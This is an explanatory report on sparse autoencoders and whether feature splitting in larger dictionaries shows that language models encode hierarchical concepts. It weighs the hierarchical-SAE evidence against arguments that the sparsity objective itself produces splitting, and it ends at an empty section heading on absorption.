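# Is feature splitting in larger dictionaries evidence of hierarchical concepts in models?

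## What feature splitting is and what would count as a hierarchy

Researchers can describe a neural network's internal activity with learned dictionaries of different sizes. Feature splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary trained on the same activity. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature that responds to mathematical text, while a larger one often has separate features for geometry and topology instead. Because geometry and topology are parts of mathematics, this split could reflect a hierarchy in the network, with general concepts above their special cases, but there are other possible explanations. Choosing among them depends on how the dictionary is learned and on what it would mean for a network to have a hierarchy.

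### Activations as sparse sums of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers compute with. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a very small one-layer language model whose activation vectors had 512 entries, one for each neuron.

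Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails. One neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which have nothing obvious in common. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the activation space (a particular mixture of neurons) instead of its own neuron. In this report, a feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not any method finds it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the underlying assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, which says that the activation vector is roughly the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's value on the input.

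When there are more directions than dimensions, many combinations of features give the same vector, so nobody can undo such a sum in general. The problem is easier when few features are active, and most features are absent from most inputs. Arabic script, for example, makes up only 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model. Shi and colleagues give an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, measuring the vector along each direction and discarding the negative results recovers its strength exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the vector is the same as if no features were active. So a method for recovering features from activations has to assume that few features are active at once.

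### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds this assumption into a small network of its own, which learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions at a time. Its units are latents, each with a direction and with an activation strength on every input, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. The first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes the strengths:

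f(x) = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

The matrix E has one row per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, adds the directions back together:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions, E, b and c so as to lower a loss, averaged over a great many activation vectors (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues):

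loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activation strengths multiplied by a weight λ that the experimenter picks. Each direction must have length one. Otherwise, as Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions to match.

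*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, explains that the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels that lose the original activation, while the L1 term stops it from activating many latents weakly on every input. Neither term rewards a latent for matching a concept or for having a particular relation to another latent. The loss also doesn't measure what the rest of the model does with x. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat a latent's effect on the model's output as a separate check on whether the latent is real.

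The L1 penalty is also known to push activation strengths below their true values. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this with the TopK variant, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero. TopK needs no L1 term because the cut-off itself limits L0, the count of active latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, note that whether a latent fires in a ReLU SAE depends only on its own score, whereas in a TopK SAE a latent with a positive score stays silent if k others score higher. This matters for splitting because a broad latent with a positive score can be silent on an input where narrower latents score higher.

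### One base64 latent, then three

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on the same layer, with the same λ. Their best-known case of splitting involves base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. The SAE with 512 latents has one that seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 latents has three for base64, and the SAE with 16,384 has many more.

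Of the three, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it fires on strings that decode to ordinary text. The digit latent raises the probability of base64 tokens in general, but raises that of further digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would normally form one token, so a digit standing alone is a hint that the next token is something else. An artefact of the dictionary would be unlikely to match such a detail, which is a fair reason to think that the model makes the distinction too.

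The example is not a tidy hierarchy, though. The three latents do not divide base64 by a single criterion, because being a letter or a digit depends on the current token, while decoding to text depends on the whole string. The claim that they replaced the old latent is based on their activations, which together seem to cover those of the old latent.

Larger comparisons need an explicit rule for matching latents across separately trained dictionaries, and the choice of rule somewhat affects the resulting shape. Bricken and colleagues compared activation patterns in a group of latents for mathematics and physics. For each pair, they took the tokens on which one latent fires, computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' strengths there, did the same for the other latent's tokens, and kept the larger value. (Cosine similarity is 1 for patterns that are proportional to each other and 0 for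 unrelated ones.) Restricting the tokens lets a narrow latent match a broad one that also fires in many other places. They linked pairs whose value exceeded about 0.4, a threshold they chose partly to keep the diagram legible. The result was "more complex than a tree" because latents at one width both split and merged to form those at the next.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared directions instead. They trained eight SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and linked two latents if the cosine similarity of their directions exceeded 0.7. For a pair of SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B they used 0.4, so the threshold has to be calibrated. They checked the rule by inserting latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one. Latents without a close match tended to improve the reconstruction, which means that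 they carried information the narrow SAE had missed. Latents with a close match tended to worsen it, because the narrow SAE already represented the same information. Widening a dictionary therefore adds latents for new information as well as splitting existing latents. Some of the matched latents also resembled several latents of the narrow SAE at once.

O'Neill and colleagues studied embeddings of scientific abstracts (vectors that summarise a whole text). They matched each latent in the larger SAE to the single most similar latent in the smaller one. This makes it easy to trace a lineage, but it gives every narrow latent exactly one parent, so the links form trees regardless of the data. Some of the matched latents were barely related in meaning.

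Absorption is a related effect in which a broad latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers, because training favors one active latent over two. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a latent for female names does not fire on "Lily" once another latent detects only that name.

### Three senses in which a model might have a hierarchy

Someone who says that a model "has" a hierarchy may mean only that the concepts its latents fire on are nested in human language or in the data. For example, the meaning of the words and the facts of the world both make every labrador a dog, so passages about labradors are also passages about dogs. This nesting would exist even if nobody had ever trained a model.

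A stronger claim is that the model's activations encode the nesting. For instance, the vector for a passage about labradors might contain a component for dogs in general plus one specific to labradors. This could easily be false, because a model could give "dog" and "labrador" unrelated directions and still predict text well.

A still stronger claim is that the model's computation uses the nesting. If so, later layers would apply what the model has learned about dogs to labradors through the shared component, and removing that component would change the model's behaviour for labradors too. Shi and colleagues' six-level scale of claims about features helps distinguish this claim from weaker ones. The lower levels concern whether one can read a feature from the activations and identify its direction. Claims about use are near the top, and testing them requires intervening on the feature and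 measuring what changes.

Feature splitting is observed in dictionaries, but people offer it as evidence that a model's activations encode a hierarchy, or that its computation uses one. To support either claim, splitting must reflect more than the structure of the data. Bricken and colleagues tested a general version of this concern by randomly shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of the latents fired on a single token, and most of the others were hard to describe sensibly, so training does add structure to the activations beyond what the distribution of tokens alone supplies. But this comparison measured how interpretable the latents were, and interpretable latents need not be nested.

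The evidence from outputs has a similar limit. In the mathematics example, a broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". The model evidently uses the narrower distinction, but this does not show that it uses the relation between the narrow concept and the broad one, which a hierarchy in the computation would require.

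There is also a gap between splitting and hierarchy that the shared vocabulary of parents and children tends to hide. Zhang and colleagues define both in terms of the sets of inputs on which latents fire. In splitting, the set for a broad latent in one dictionary roughly equals the union of several sets in another dictionary, and those sets barely overlap. In a hierarchy, the set for the child lies inside the set for the parent, and both belong to the same dictionary. After a clean split the wide dictionary has no parent left for the children to lie inside. Dorrell accordingly raises the opposite question, whether splitting is evidence that networks do *not* encode hierarchies, since one might expect a faithful dictionary to keep "base64" alongside "ASCII in base64". (Dorrell's answer is that it probably is not, for reasons that lie in the training objective.)

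Parent features sometimes remain alongside their children. O'Neill and colleagues describe "feature families" within a single SAE, where a frequently active parent fires together with rarer children that seldom fire with one another. Across their six SAEs, between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family that passed their test of interpretability. They found the families by building a spanning tree from counts of how often latents fire together. This procedure always returns a tree, so the clear hierarchical shape is partly due to the method.

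Even when latents really are nested, the concepts may not be. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on twelve overlapping clusters of points in a plane, none of which was a subcategory of another. For each cluster, they found the region where all the latents covering that cluster fired together. The regions for inner clusters contained 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters contained only 70–73% of their inner neighbours. This asymmetry looks like a parent–child relation, but it came from the positions of the clusters and the shape of the latents' boundaries.

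### Four structures that the word may cover

"Hierarchy" usually suggests a tree, as in biological classification, where each concept has at most one parent and siblings do not overlap. A looser structure is a graph in which a child may have several parents, as a pet dog is both a dog and a pet. Features might also form a flat set, like colour and shape, where they can occur together on the same input but none is a special case of another. Or they might form a continuum, like the months of the year on a circle, where any division into separate pieces is a convention. A feature that varies in this way is called a feature manifold.

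The evidence from real models fits a strict tree poorly. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on tokens grouped by their opening letters. These groups nest exactly, since every word that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each string of opening letters, they picked the latent with the smallest activation set that still fired on at least 70% of the matching tokens. Of 58,104 nested pairs of strings, only 0.8% had latents whose activation sets were nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, both strings led to the same latent, and in 29% the two activation sets were not nested at all. This seems to be because the latents detect a letter near the start of a word, so words starting with "tw" are grouped with both "t" and "w". Spelling is a narrow subject, but weekdays showed a similar pattern, with their own latents mostly outside the latent for time.

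A latent with several parents is still ambiguous evidence of a hierarchy. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that independently represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and shape. A large one could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square" or "red circle", and would need only one active latent per object instead of two. "Blue square" then looks like a child of both "blue" and "square", even though the network's features are flat by assumption and the new latent adds no information.

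"Blue square" would be a feature in its own right if it had some content beyond blue plus square. Bricken and colleagues discuss a plausible case, the hundreds of latents for "the" in text on particular subjects. A model that merely added "the" to "physics" would raise the probability of words that tend to follow "the" and, separately, of words that are common in physics. To predict specifically the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics, it needs a feature for the combination. Bricken and colleagues expect that models have such features to some extent, but they grant that the L1 penalty may also push the dictionary towards combinations that the model does not have.

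Feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one, can occur whether the underlying structure is a tree, a graph, a flat set or a continuum. One interpretation is that the broad latent and its successors are a parent and its children in a hierarchy that the model represents, seen at two levels of detail. Another is that the reconstruction and sparsity terms in the training objective produce splitting by themselves, whether or not the model has a hierarchy. A third is that the narrow latents are neighbouring patches of a continuous feature, which a wider dictionary divides more finely. The most recent is that splitting occurs in dictionaries of intermediate size, and the broad features return as separate latents once the dictionary is large enough.

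## The view that splitting reveals a hierarchy in the model

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, call splitting "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model" and have built a method that exploits it. Many other researchers have treated splitting as a nuisance, because it is hard to call any one set of latents the model's own features if the latents change whenever someone widens the dictionary. The case for the hierarchical view is an inference to the best explanation. The narrow latents are interpretable, they divide the inputs that activate the broad latent along lines that people recognise, and their directions lie close together. One would expect all of this if the model stored special cases as variations on a general concept.

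### Sensible fragments with similar directions

Bricken and colleagues found splits that mostly make sense and match differences in the model's predictions, although a wider SAE could in principle divide a broad latent arbitrarily. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, one for abstract algebra and topology raises the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup", while one for gravitation and field theory raises that of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". SAE training doesn't use the model's output, so this match is independent evidence that the model distinguishes the two subjects.

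Many latents also recur across models. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start, trained an SAE on it, and matched each latent from the first model's SAE to its closest counterpart in the second. The median correlation between the activations of a latent and its counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. They suggest that some latents match poorly because the two dictionaries split the same material differently, so where the splits fall may depend partly on chance.

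The evidence from directions comes from Bricken and colleagues, who pooled the latents of three dictionaries and plotted their directions in two dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighbouring points close together. The base64 latents formed one tight cluster and the latents for Arabic script formed another.

Clusters of this kind would suggest a hierarchy because a shared parent component would produce them. Suppose a model represents a labrador as the sum of a general "dog" component of length a and a "labrador" component of length b, and a poodle as the sum of the same dog component and a "poodle" component of length b, with all three components perpendicular to each other. A latent for labradors then points along the sum of its two components. Its cosine similarity is a²/(a² + b²) with the poodle latent and a/√(a² + b²) with the general dog direction. If a and b are equal,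 these are 0.5 and about 0.71, whereas two unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions usually have a similarity near zero.

Bricken and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion. They conjecture that there is an idealised set of features that a dictionary of unlimited width would return, and that similar features in this set lie at small angles to each other. A narrow dictionary has too few latents for all of them, so it returns broader features that roughly cover the same set. They attribute the small angles mainly to the features' similar effects on the model's output. For example, if a model has several features for full stops in different contexts, all of them should predict a space followed by a capital letter.

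This conjecture also accounts for some odd latents in narrow dictionaries, such as one that fires whenever a word begins with the separate token "P". Using capacity on such a feature would help the model little, since it could get the same effect by learning which tokens tend to follow "P". Wider dictionaries have many latents for "P" in particular contexts, with different effects on the output, and the narrow dictionary apparently merged them.

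On this account, the narrow latents are closer to the model's real features, and the broad latent is a summary that the dictionary learns because it has too few latents. This is a weaker claim than Luo and colleagues make. Both accounts say that siblings share a component, but only a hierarchy requires the model to represent the general concept in its own right. Clustering is therefore consistent with both accounts, and neighbouring patches of a continuous feature would also have similar directions. Splitting alone doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because Dorrell derives that a latent that fires only while another is active is unstable under the dictionary objective, so nested concepts split whatever the model encodes. The case for a hierarchy therefore depends largely on how latents of different widths relate to each other, which Luo and colleagues set out to measure.

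### How the hierarchical SAE learns a forest

Their Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoder (HSAE) consists of four dictionaries, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, trained together on 100 million activation vectors from layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary is an SAE with its own reconstruction error and an L0 penalty that keeps about 50 latents active per input. Since each dictionary reconstructs the whole activation vector separately, an active parent does not use up any of the roughly 50 active latents available to its children in the next dictionary.

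A latent in any but the narrowest dictionary can have one parent, which must belong to the next narrower dictionary. For a parent p with m children, training adds the penalty

‖f_p(x)d_p − (f₁(x)d₁ + … + f_m(x)d_m)‖²

where f is again a latent's activation strength and d its direction. The penalty is zero when the children together contribute the same vector to their reconstruction as the parent contributes to its own. If only one child fires, it has to reproduce the parent's contribution alone, so its direction must be close to the parent's. If a child fires while the parent and the other children are silent, its whole contribution counts as error, and so does the parent's if it fires without any child. Luo and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the reconstruction error.

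At each training step, they also give every parent a 5% chance of being replaced in its dictionary's reconstruction by the summed contributions of its children. The children must then substitute for the parent alongside the other latents of the narrower dictionary.

Every 5,000 training steps, the method updates each latent's parent to the latent in the next narrower dictionary whose encoder row is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest best match get no parent, because some concepts may not belong in any tree. Luo and colleagues also tried matching by decoder direction and by how often two latents fire together, with nearly the same results.

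The result is a forest of small trees, some of them very neat. One tree starts from a latent for expressions of time, which has separate children for daily and longer timescales. Below the daily one are latents for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day such as morning and afternoon. Another tree goes from science, technology and research in general to scientific disciplines, then to the names of particular disciplines, such as biology. Luo and colleagues warn that such labels oversimplify what the latents do and that there may be counterexamples. The examples are also hand-picked, so averages over the whole forest matter more.

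### What separately trained dictionaries show

For comparison, Luo and colleagues separately trained four ordinary SAEs of the same widths, then linked their latents by the same similarity rule. This baseline is the most relevant to what splitting reveals, because nothing in the training encouraged latents in different dictionaries to fire together. The linking rule still imposes a tree shape, since it allows each latent only one parent.

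The table gives two of Luo and colleagues' measures. Activation coverage is averaged over all linked pairs. For the Hamming distance, they predicted that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counted the parents for which the prediction was wrong, so lower is better.

| Activations | Coverage, separate SAEs | Coverage, HSAE | Wrong predictions, separate SAEs | Wrong predictions, HSAE |
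|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 0.651 | 0.752 | 34.6 | 23.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 0.662 | 0.769 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.729 | 0.800 | 30.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.309 | 0.347 | 46.4 | 28.7 |

In the separate SAEs for layer 13, the parent is active on about two thirds of the inputs that activate the child. With 50 of 2,048 latents active at a time, the average latent in the narrowest dictionary fires on 2.4% of inputs, and the average is even lower in wider dictionaries. Random pairs would therefore seldom come close to 66% unless the parent was extremely common. So latents in a wide dictionary tend to fire on inputs that also activate their parents in a narrower one, even without being trained to do so.

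There are reasons to discount this figure, though. Latents with similar encoder rows respond to similar activation vectors, so linking the most similar ones selects pairs that fire together. Some of the pairs are also probably not splits. O'Neill and colleagues found many latents that recur almost unchanged in a wider SAE, and such a pair has coverage near 1 even though the second latent does not refine the first. This may matter a good deal here because each dictionary is only twice as wide as the one before. Once a fifth of the latents are set aside, parents have an average of 1.6 children, so many must have one or none.

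The asymmetry between parent and child is also weaker evidence than it seems that the parent is the broader concept. The parent is active on 66% of the child's inputs, while the child is active on only 34% of the parent's. For any one pair, the ratio of these two shares equals the parent's firing rate divided by the child's. All four dictionaries have about 50 active latents per input, so when the width doubles, the average latent fires half as often. That alone predicts a ratio of about 2, and the observed ratio is 1.9.

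The remaining association is real but loose. By definition, a child's presence implies its parent's, but a third of the child activations in the separate SAEs for Gemma break this rule. For Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, more than two thirds do. Luo and colleagues cite the Qwen result as a sign that their method generalises, since the HSAE beats the baseline there too, but the result is poor evidence for a hierarchy in Qwen.

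Single SAEs trained without an imposed tree structure offer some further support. In the feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found in embeddings of astronomy abstracts, a parent typically co-occurred with its children 7 to 12 times as often as the children did with one another. One would expect this pattern from a general concept with mutually exclusive special cases. In computer science abstracts, the ratio was only between 1.2 and 3.5.

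In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 6,144 latents on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. They linked a narrower "child" latent to a broader "parent" if at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on images that also activated the parent. These links included about a third of the latents. Judged by the images that activated them, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. The linking rule required latents to fire together, but didn't require their meanings to be related. The activations fitted a hierarchy less well, since parents were often weaker than the children they fired with and often fired with no child at all.

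### Does the HSAE find its links or make them?

The HSAE does better than the baseline on both measures in every row of the table, but it was trained to do so. Its training penalizes a child that fires without its parent and a parent that fires without a child, which are the errors that the two measures count. Luo and colleagues also ran ablation experiments, in which they removed one component at a time. For layer 13, the number of wrong predictions was 36.1 for the baseline, 29.7 for the HSAE without the penalty, 22.2 with the penalty but without random swapping, and 21.3 for the full method. Most of the HSAE's advantage therefore depends on penalizing the same errors that are being measured, and tells us little about Gemma.

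Luo and colleagues can reply that imposing the tree barely worsens reconstruction. The HSAE's narrowest dictionary explains 61.2% of the variance in the activations and its widest explains 71.0%, compared with 61.3% and 71.2% for the separate SAEs. If a tree did not fit the activations, forcing one on the dictionary should make the reconstruction worse, and it does when the penalty's weight is too high. The tree also had the unplanned benefit of reducing absorption. On a benchmark where a score of 1 means no absorption, the widest dictionary scored 0.922 and its separately trained counterpart 0.844.

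This reply has some force, but it shows only that Gemma's activations are compatible with a tree. The HSAE and the baseline reconstruct those activations equally well, although only the HSAE has tightly linked latents. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to consider the HSAE the truer description.

The unassigned latents are a weaker defence. When Luo and colleagues forced every latent to have a parent, the number of wrong predictions rose from 21.3 to 24.0, and they conclude that a partial tree captures the structure of the activations better. But they chose to leave 20% of latents unassigned, and leaving out the worst-matched fifth would probably improve the average on almost any data.

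A test of meaning provides better support, because the HSAE's loss has no term for meaning. Luo and colleagues sampled 5,000 linked pairs of latents and gave a language model, Qwen3-Max, passages that activate each latent. They asked it whether one latent's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the other's. The answer was yes significantly more often for pairs from the HSAE than for pairs from the baseline.

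Building a tree into an SAE does not guarantee such a result. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) introduced another SAE with a built-in hierarchy and reported better reconstruction and interpretability on language models. When Grandien and colleagues trained that design on image embeddings, parents and children fired together as intended, but the links had no semantic meaning. *Tree SAE* describes a similar mismatch in a language model, where a latent for expressions of time was active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The judge's verdict therefore adds evidence about meaning that coverage can't supply.

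However, the judge had a fairly easy task. It was not asked which of the two latents was the parent, so a yes does not confirm that the broader concept belongs to the smaller dictionary. Ten of the 15 passages for each latent were those that activated it most strongly, so the judge saw few weaker activations. The nested meanings could also come from the language alone, regardless of how the model represents it. The best reply to this last objection is that the links come from encoder rows, without reference to the text. If latents with similar rows tend to have nested meanings, then the nesting is reflected to some extent in how the model arranges its activations.

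Luo and colleagues looked for that trace directly in UMAP plots of the activation vectors that trigger particular latents. Vectors that trigger siblings lie close together, while those that trigger a latent from a distant branch form a separate group. They take this as a sign that the activations themselves contain the hierarchy. But siblings share a parent because their encoder rows resemble the same third row, so one would expect similar vectors to trigger them anyway. Siblings in the HSAE also fire together no more often than in the baseline, which is more informative because it makes it unlikely that they are simply duplicates. They could be mutually exclusive special cases of one concept, or adjacent parts of a continuum.

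Even with the penalty, about a quarter of child activations in layer 13 occur without the parent. Luo and colleagues leave open whether a better method would remove these mismatches or whether some of the model's activations are not hierarchical.

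## The view that the training objective produces the splitting

The two patterns that are the main evidence for a hierarchy could appear even if the model's features were entirely flat. Narrow latents have similar directions, and they tend to fire on inputs that also activate a broader latent in a smaller dictionary. The L1 penalty could produce both patterns, because it is lower when one latent represents two features that often occur together than when each feature has its own latent. If this is why latents split, splitting is mainly a property of the method, and we can learn little about the model from it.

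### What it costs to activate two latents

Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions of length one, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. Suppose also that all dictionaries reconstruct every activation vector exactly, so they differ only in their L1 penalty (the sum of the latents' activation strengths). When both features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions. Two separate latents reproduce it by activating with strength 1 each, which gives a penalty of 2. The vector is the diagonal of a unit square, so its length is √2, or about 1.41, and a single latent pointing along the diagonal can reproduce it with a penalty of 1.41.

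The table compares the costs for two pairs of features. In the nested pair, the parent is present on 10% of inputs and the child on 1%, always with the parent. In the independent pair, features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, so they occur together on 1% by chance.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Cost with separate latents | Cost with a combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 9% | 1 | 1 |
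| Parent and child | 1% | 2 | 1.41 |
| **Mean over all inputs, nested case** | | **0.11** | **0.104** |
| A alone | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1% | 2 | 1.41 |
| **Mean over all inputs, independent case** | | **0.20** | **0.194** |

The combined latent lowers the mean sparsity penalty by 0.01 × (2 − √2), or about 0.006, in both cases. The reduction depends only on how often the two features occur together, not on whether one implies the other, so splitting lowers the penalty whether or not the features form a hierarchy.

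The cases differ in how many latents they need. The child never occurs without its parent, so the combined latent can replace the child's own latent, and the dictionary still needs only two. A and B each sometimes occur without the other, so they keep their own latents and the combined latent is a third. A wider dictionary has extra latents, so one would expect combinations to appear as the dictionary grows. The encoder of an ordinary SAE can implement both solutions. For example, the latent for A can subtract B's strength from A's, so that it stays inactive when both are present.

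In the independent case, the combined latent could easily be mistaken for a child of A. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with A's, and two combined latents that share A, such as "A and B" and "A and C", have a similarity of 0.5. These values match the earlier example of labradors and poodles, which share a "dog" component. Activation coverage does not distinguish the two cases either. If a narrower dictionary has separate latents for A and B, its latent for A is active on every input that activates the wider dictionary's combined latent, so the coverage is 100%.

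Nested features still have an advantage, because a child always occurs with its parent, while independent features rarely occur together. If B were as rare as the child, it would occur with A on only 0.1% of inputs, and the saving would be a tenth as large. Splitting is therefore some evidence that features often occur together. Nested concepts can cause this, but so can other patterns, such as a common word that appears in every text on a popular subject.

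The same arithmetic explains why a parent latent can disappear. Suppose the parent feature always occurs with one of ten children, each present on 1% of inputs. Representing the parent and children separately takes eleven latents and gives a mean sparsity penalty of 0.20. Using ten latents that each combine the parent with one child lowers the penalty to 0.14 and makes a separate parent latent unnecessary. This resembles what happened to the base64 latent.

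### Combinations that look like subcategories

Till made a similar argument in 2024. As Dorrell summarises it, an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of individual features. The "blue square" latent that Leask and colleagues imagined encodes such a combination, and some of the latents for "the" in texts on particular subjects may do the same.

Combinations can also keep real features out of the dictionary. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.1. The combined latent for A and B then lowers the loss by about 0.059 on 1% of inputs. A latent for a rare feature that the dictionary has missed would remove a squared error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.1 whenever the feature occurs, which lowers the loss by 0.9. To lower the average loss as much as the combination does, the rare feature would have to occur on about 0.065% of inputs, which is half as often as Arabic script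 occurs in the training data of Bricken and colleagues. So a wider dictionary may contain a latent for a common combination and still lack one for a rare feature that the model has.

Trained dictionaries show some evidence of combinations. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance with about four latents active per direction, so many of the original latents seem to share parts. This doesn't favour Till's account over a hierarchy, though, because a labrador direction made of a "dog" part and a "labrador" part would decompose in the same way. The experiment also covered only the directions, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the parts.

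A construction by Makelov and colleagues, also described by Shi and colleagues, is stronger evidence because its data have no finer structure. The data are points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7. The loss can therefore be lower for a fragmented description even when two latents correspond exactly to the two sources of the data.

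The same researchers found a split in GPT-2 Small that is hard to interpret as a set of subcategories. In the model's task, a name's position in the sentence can take only two values. The SAE spread this one distinction over at least ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no apparent shared meaning. Evidently, not all splits are as sensible as those Bricken and colleagues found. Shi and colleagues found no study that tests whether the ten latents have different roles in the model's computation.

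### Why nested latents are unstable

Dorrell generalises the argument, without assuming exact reconstruction or any particular features. Dorrell drops the encoder, lets each input have whatever activation strengths minimise the loss, and then works out what must be true of any dictionary that small adjustments cannot improve.

The answer concerns what the other latents do while a given latent is silent. Let mⱼ be the mean strength of latent j over all inputs, and let rⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x)/mⱼ − 1 be its rescaled strength, which is −1 when the latent is silent. Let cos θₖⱼ be the cosine similarity between the directions of latents k and j. For every latent k, the dictionary must satisfy

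(−cos θₖ₁, …, −cos θₖₙ) ∈ conv{(r₁(x), …, rₙ(x)) : fₖ(x) = 0}

Here conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a given set of points. Each input on which latent k is inactive gives a list of the rescaled strengths of all the latents. Some weighted average of these lists must equal the list of negative cosine similarities.

With only two latents, the condition is that while one is inactive, the range of the other's rescaled strength must contain the negative of their cosine similarity. In the worked example, while A is inactive, B's rescaled strength is −1 when B is absent and 9 when it is present. This range covers every possible cosine similarity, so separate latents for A and B are stable.

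A dictionary might have one latent for dogs and another for labradors. Whenever the dog latent is inactive, so is the labrador latent, and its rescaled strength is always −1. The condition then holds only if the cosine similarity is 1, which would make the two directions identical. A latent that fires only when another one does therefore cannot be part of an optimal dictionary.

A small adjustment to the two latents shows why. Suppose we tilt the labrador direction towards the dog direction by a small amount ε, and reduce the dog latent's strength on each labrador to keep the reconstruction the same. For each unit of labrador strength, the dog latent's sparsity penalty falls by ε, while the labrador latent's penalty rises by only about ε cos θ, where cos θ is the similarity of the two directions. The total penalty therefore falls unless the directions are identical. The adjustment always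 works because the dog latent is active on every labrador, so its strength can be reduced. If labradors sometimes appeared without dogs, the dog latent's strength on those inputs would have to become negative, which the model of an SAE does not allow.

Repeating the adjustment leads to absorption, where the dog latent no longer fires on labradors. If every breed has its own latent, the dog latent becomes redundant, and the result is full splitting. Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting in which one category is "any dog not covered by another latent". Both outcomes turn nested concepts into mutually exclusive ones, which an optimal dictionary can represent much more easily.

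This seems to imply that independent features stay separate, although the worked example showed that combining them also lowers the loss. The condition only covers adjustments to existing latents, and Dorrell gives a separate test for adding one. With penalty weight λ, a new latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on at least one input exceeds λ/2. The penalty makes each active latent fall short by about λ/2, so the error is about λ/2 when A occurs alone but about 0.71λ when A and B occur together. Adding a latent to a dictionary with only those two can therefore lower the loss. So nested latents are unstable at any width, while independent features combine only when the dictionary has spare latents.

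### A latent for every input

As a dictionary widens, splitting can continue to lower the loss until every data point has its own latent, according to Dorrell, who draws on an older result about matrix factorisation. Suppose an input activates two latents with different directions. Their contributions form two sides of a triangle, and their sum is the third side, which is shorter than the other two combined. A new latent pointing along that sum would give the same reconstruction with a lower loss. With enough latents, the best dictionary therefore needs only one active latent per input.

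Inputs can still share a latent if they lie on the same ray from the learned offset c, since they then differ only in strength. Inputs within λ/2 of the offset need no latent. The worked example has three rays in the independent case (A, B and both together) but only two in the nested case, so the nested case needs no extra latent. Real activation vectors seldom lie on exactly the same ray, so the number of rays would be close to the number of inputs.

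Nobody trains dictionaries anywhere near this wide, and broad features might reappear at intermediate widths. But the result conflicts with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited width would return an idealised set of the model's features. With this objective, it would return something closer to a list of the training data. Continued splitting as dictionaries grow is therefore not evidence that the model has ever finer concepts.

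Because nested latents are unstable, Dorrell also rejects the opposite inference, that losing a broad latent such as the one for base64 shows that the model has no hierarchy. An optimal dictionary cannot keep a parent alongside its children, whatever the model represents, so neither the missing parent nor the new children are evidence of whether the model has a hierarchy.

### Absorption on a spelling task

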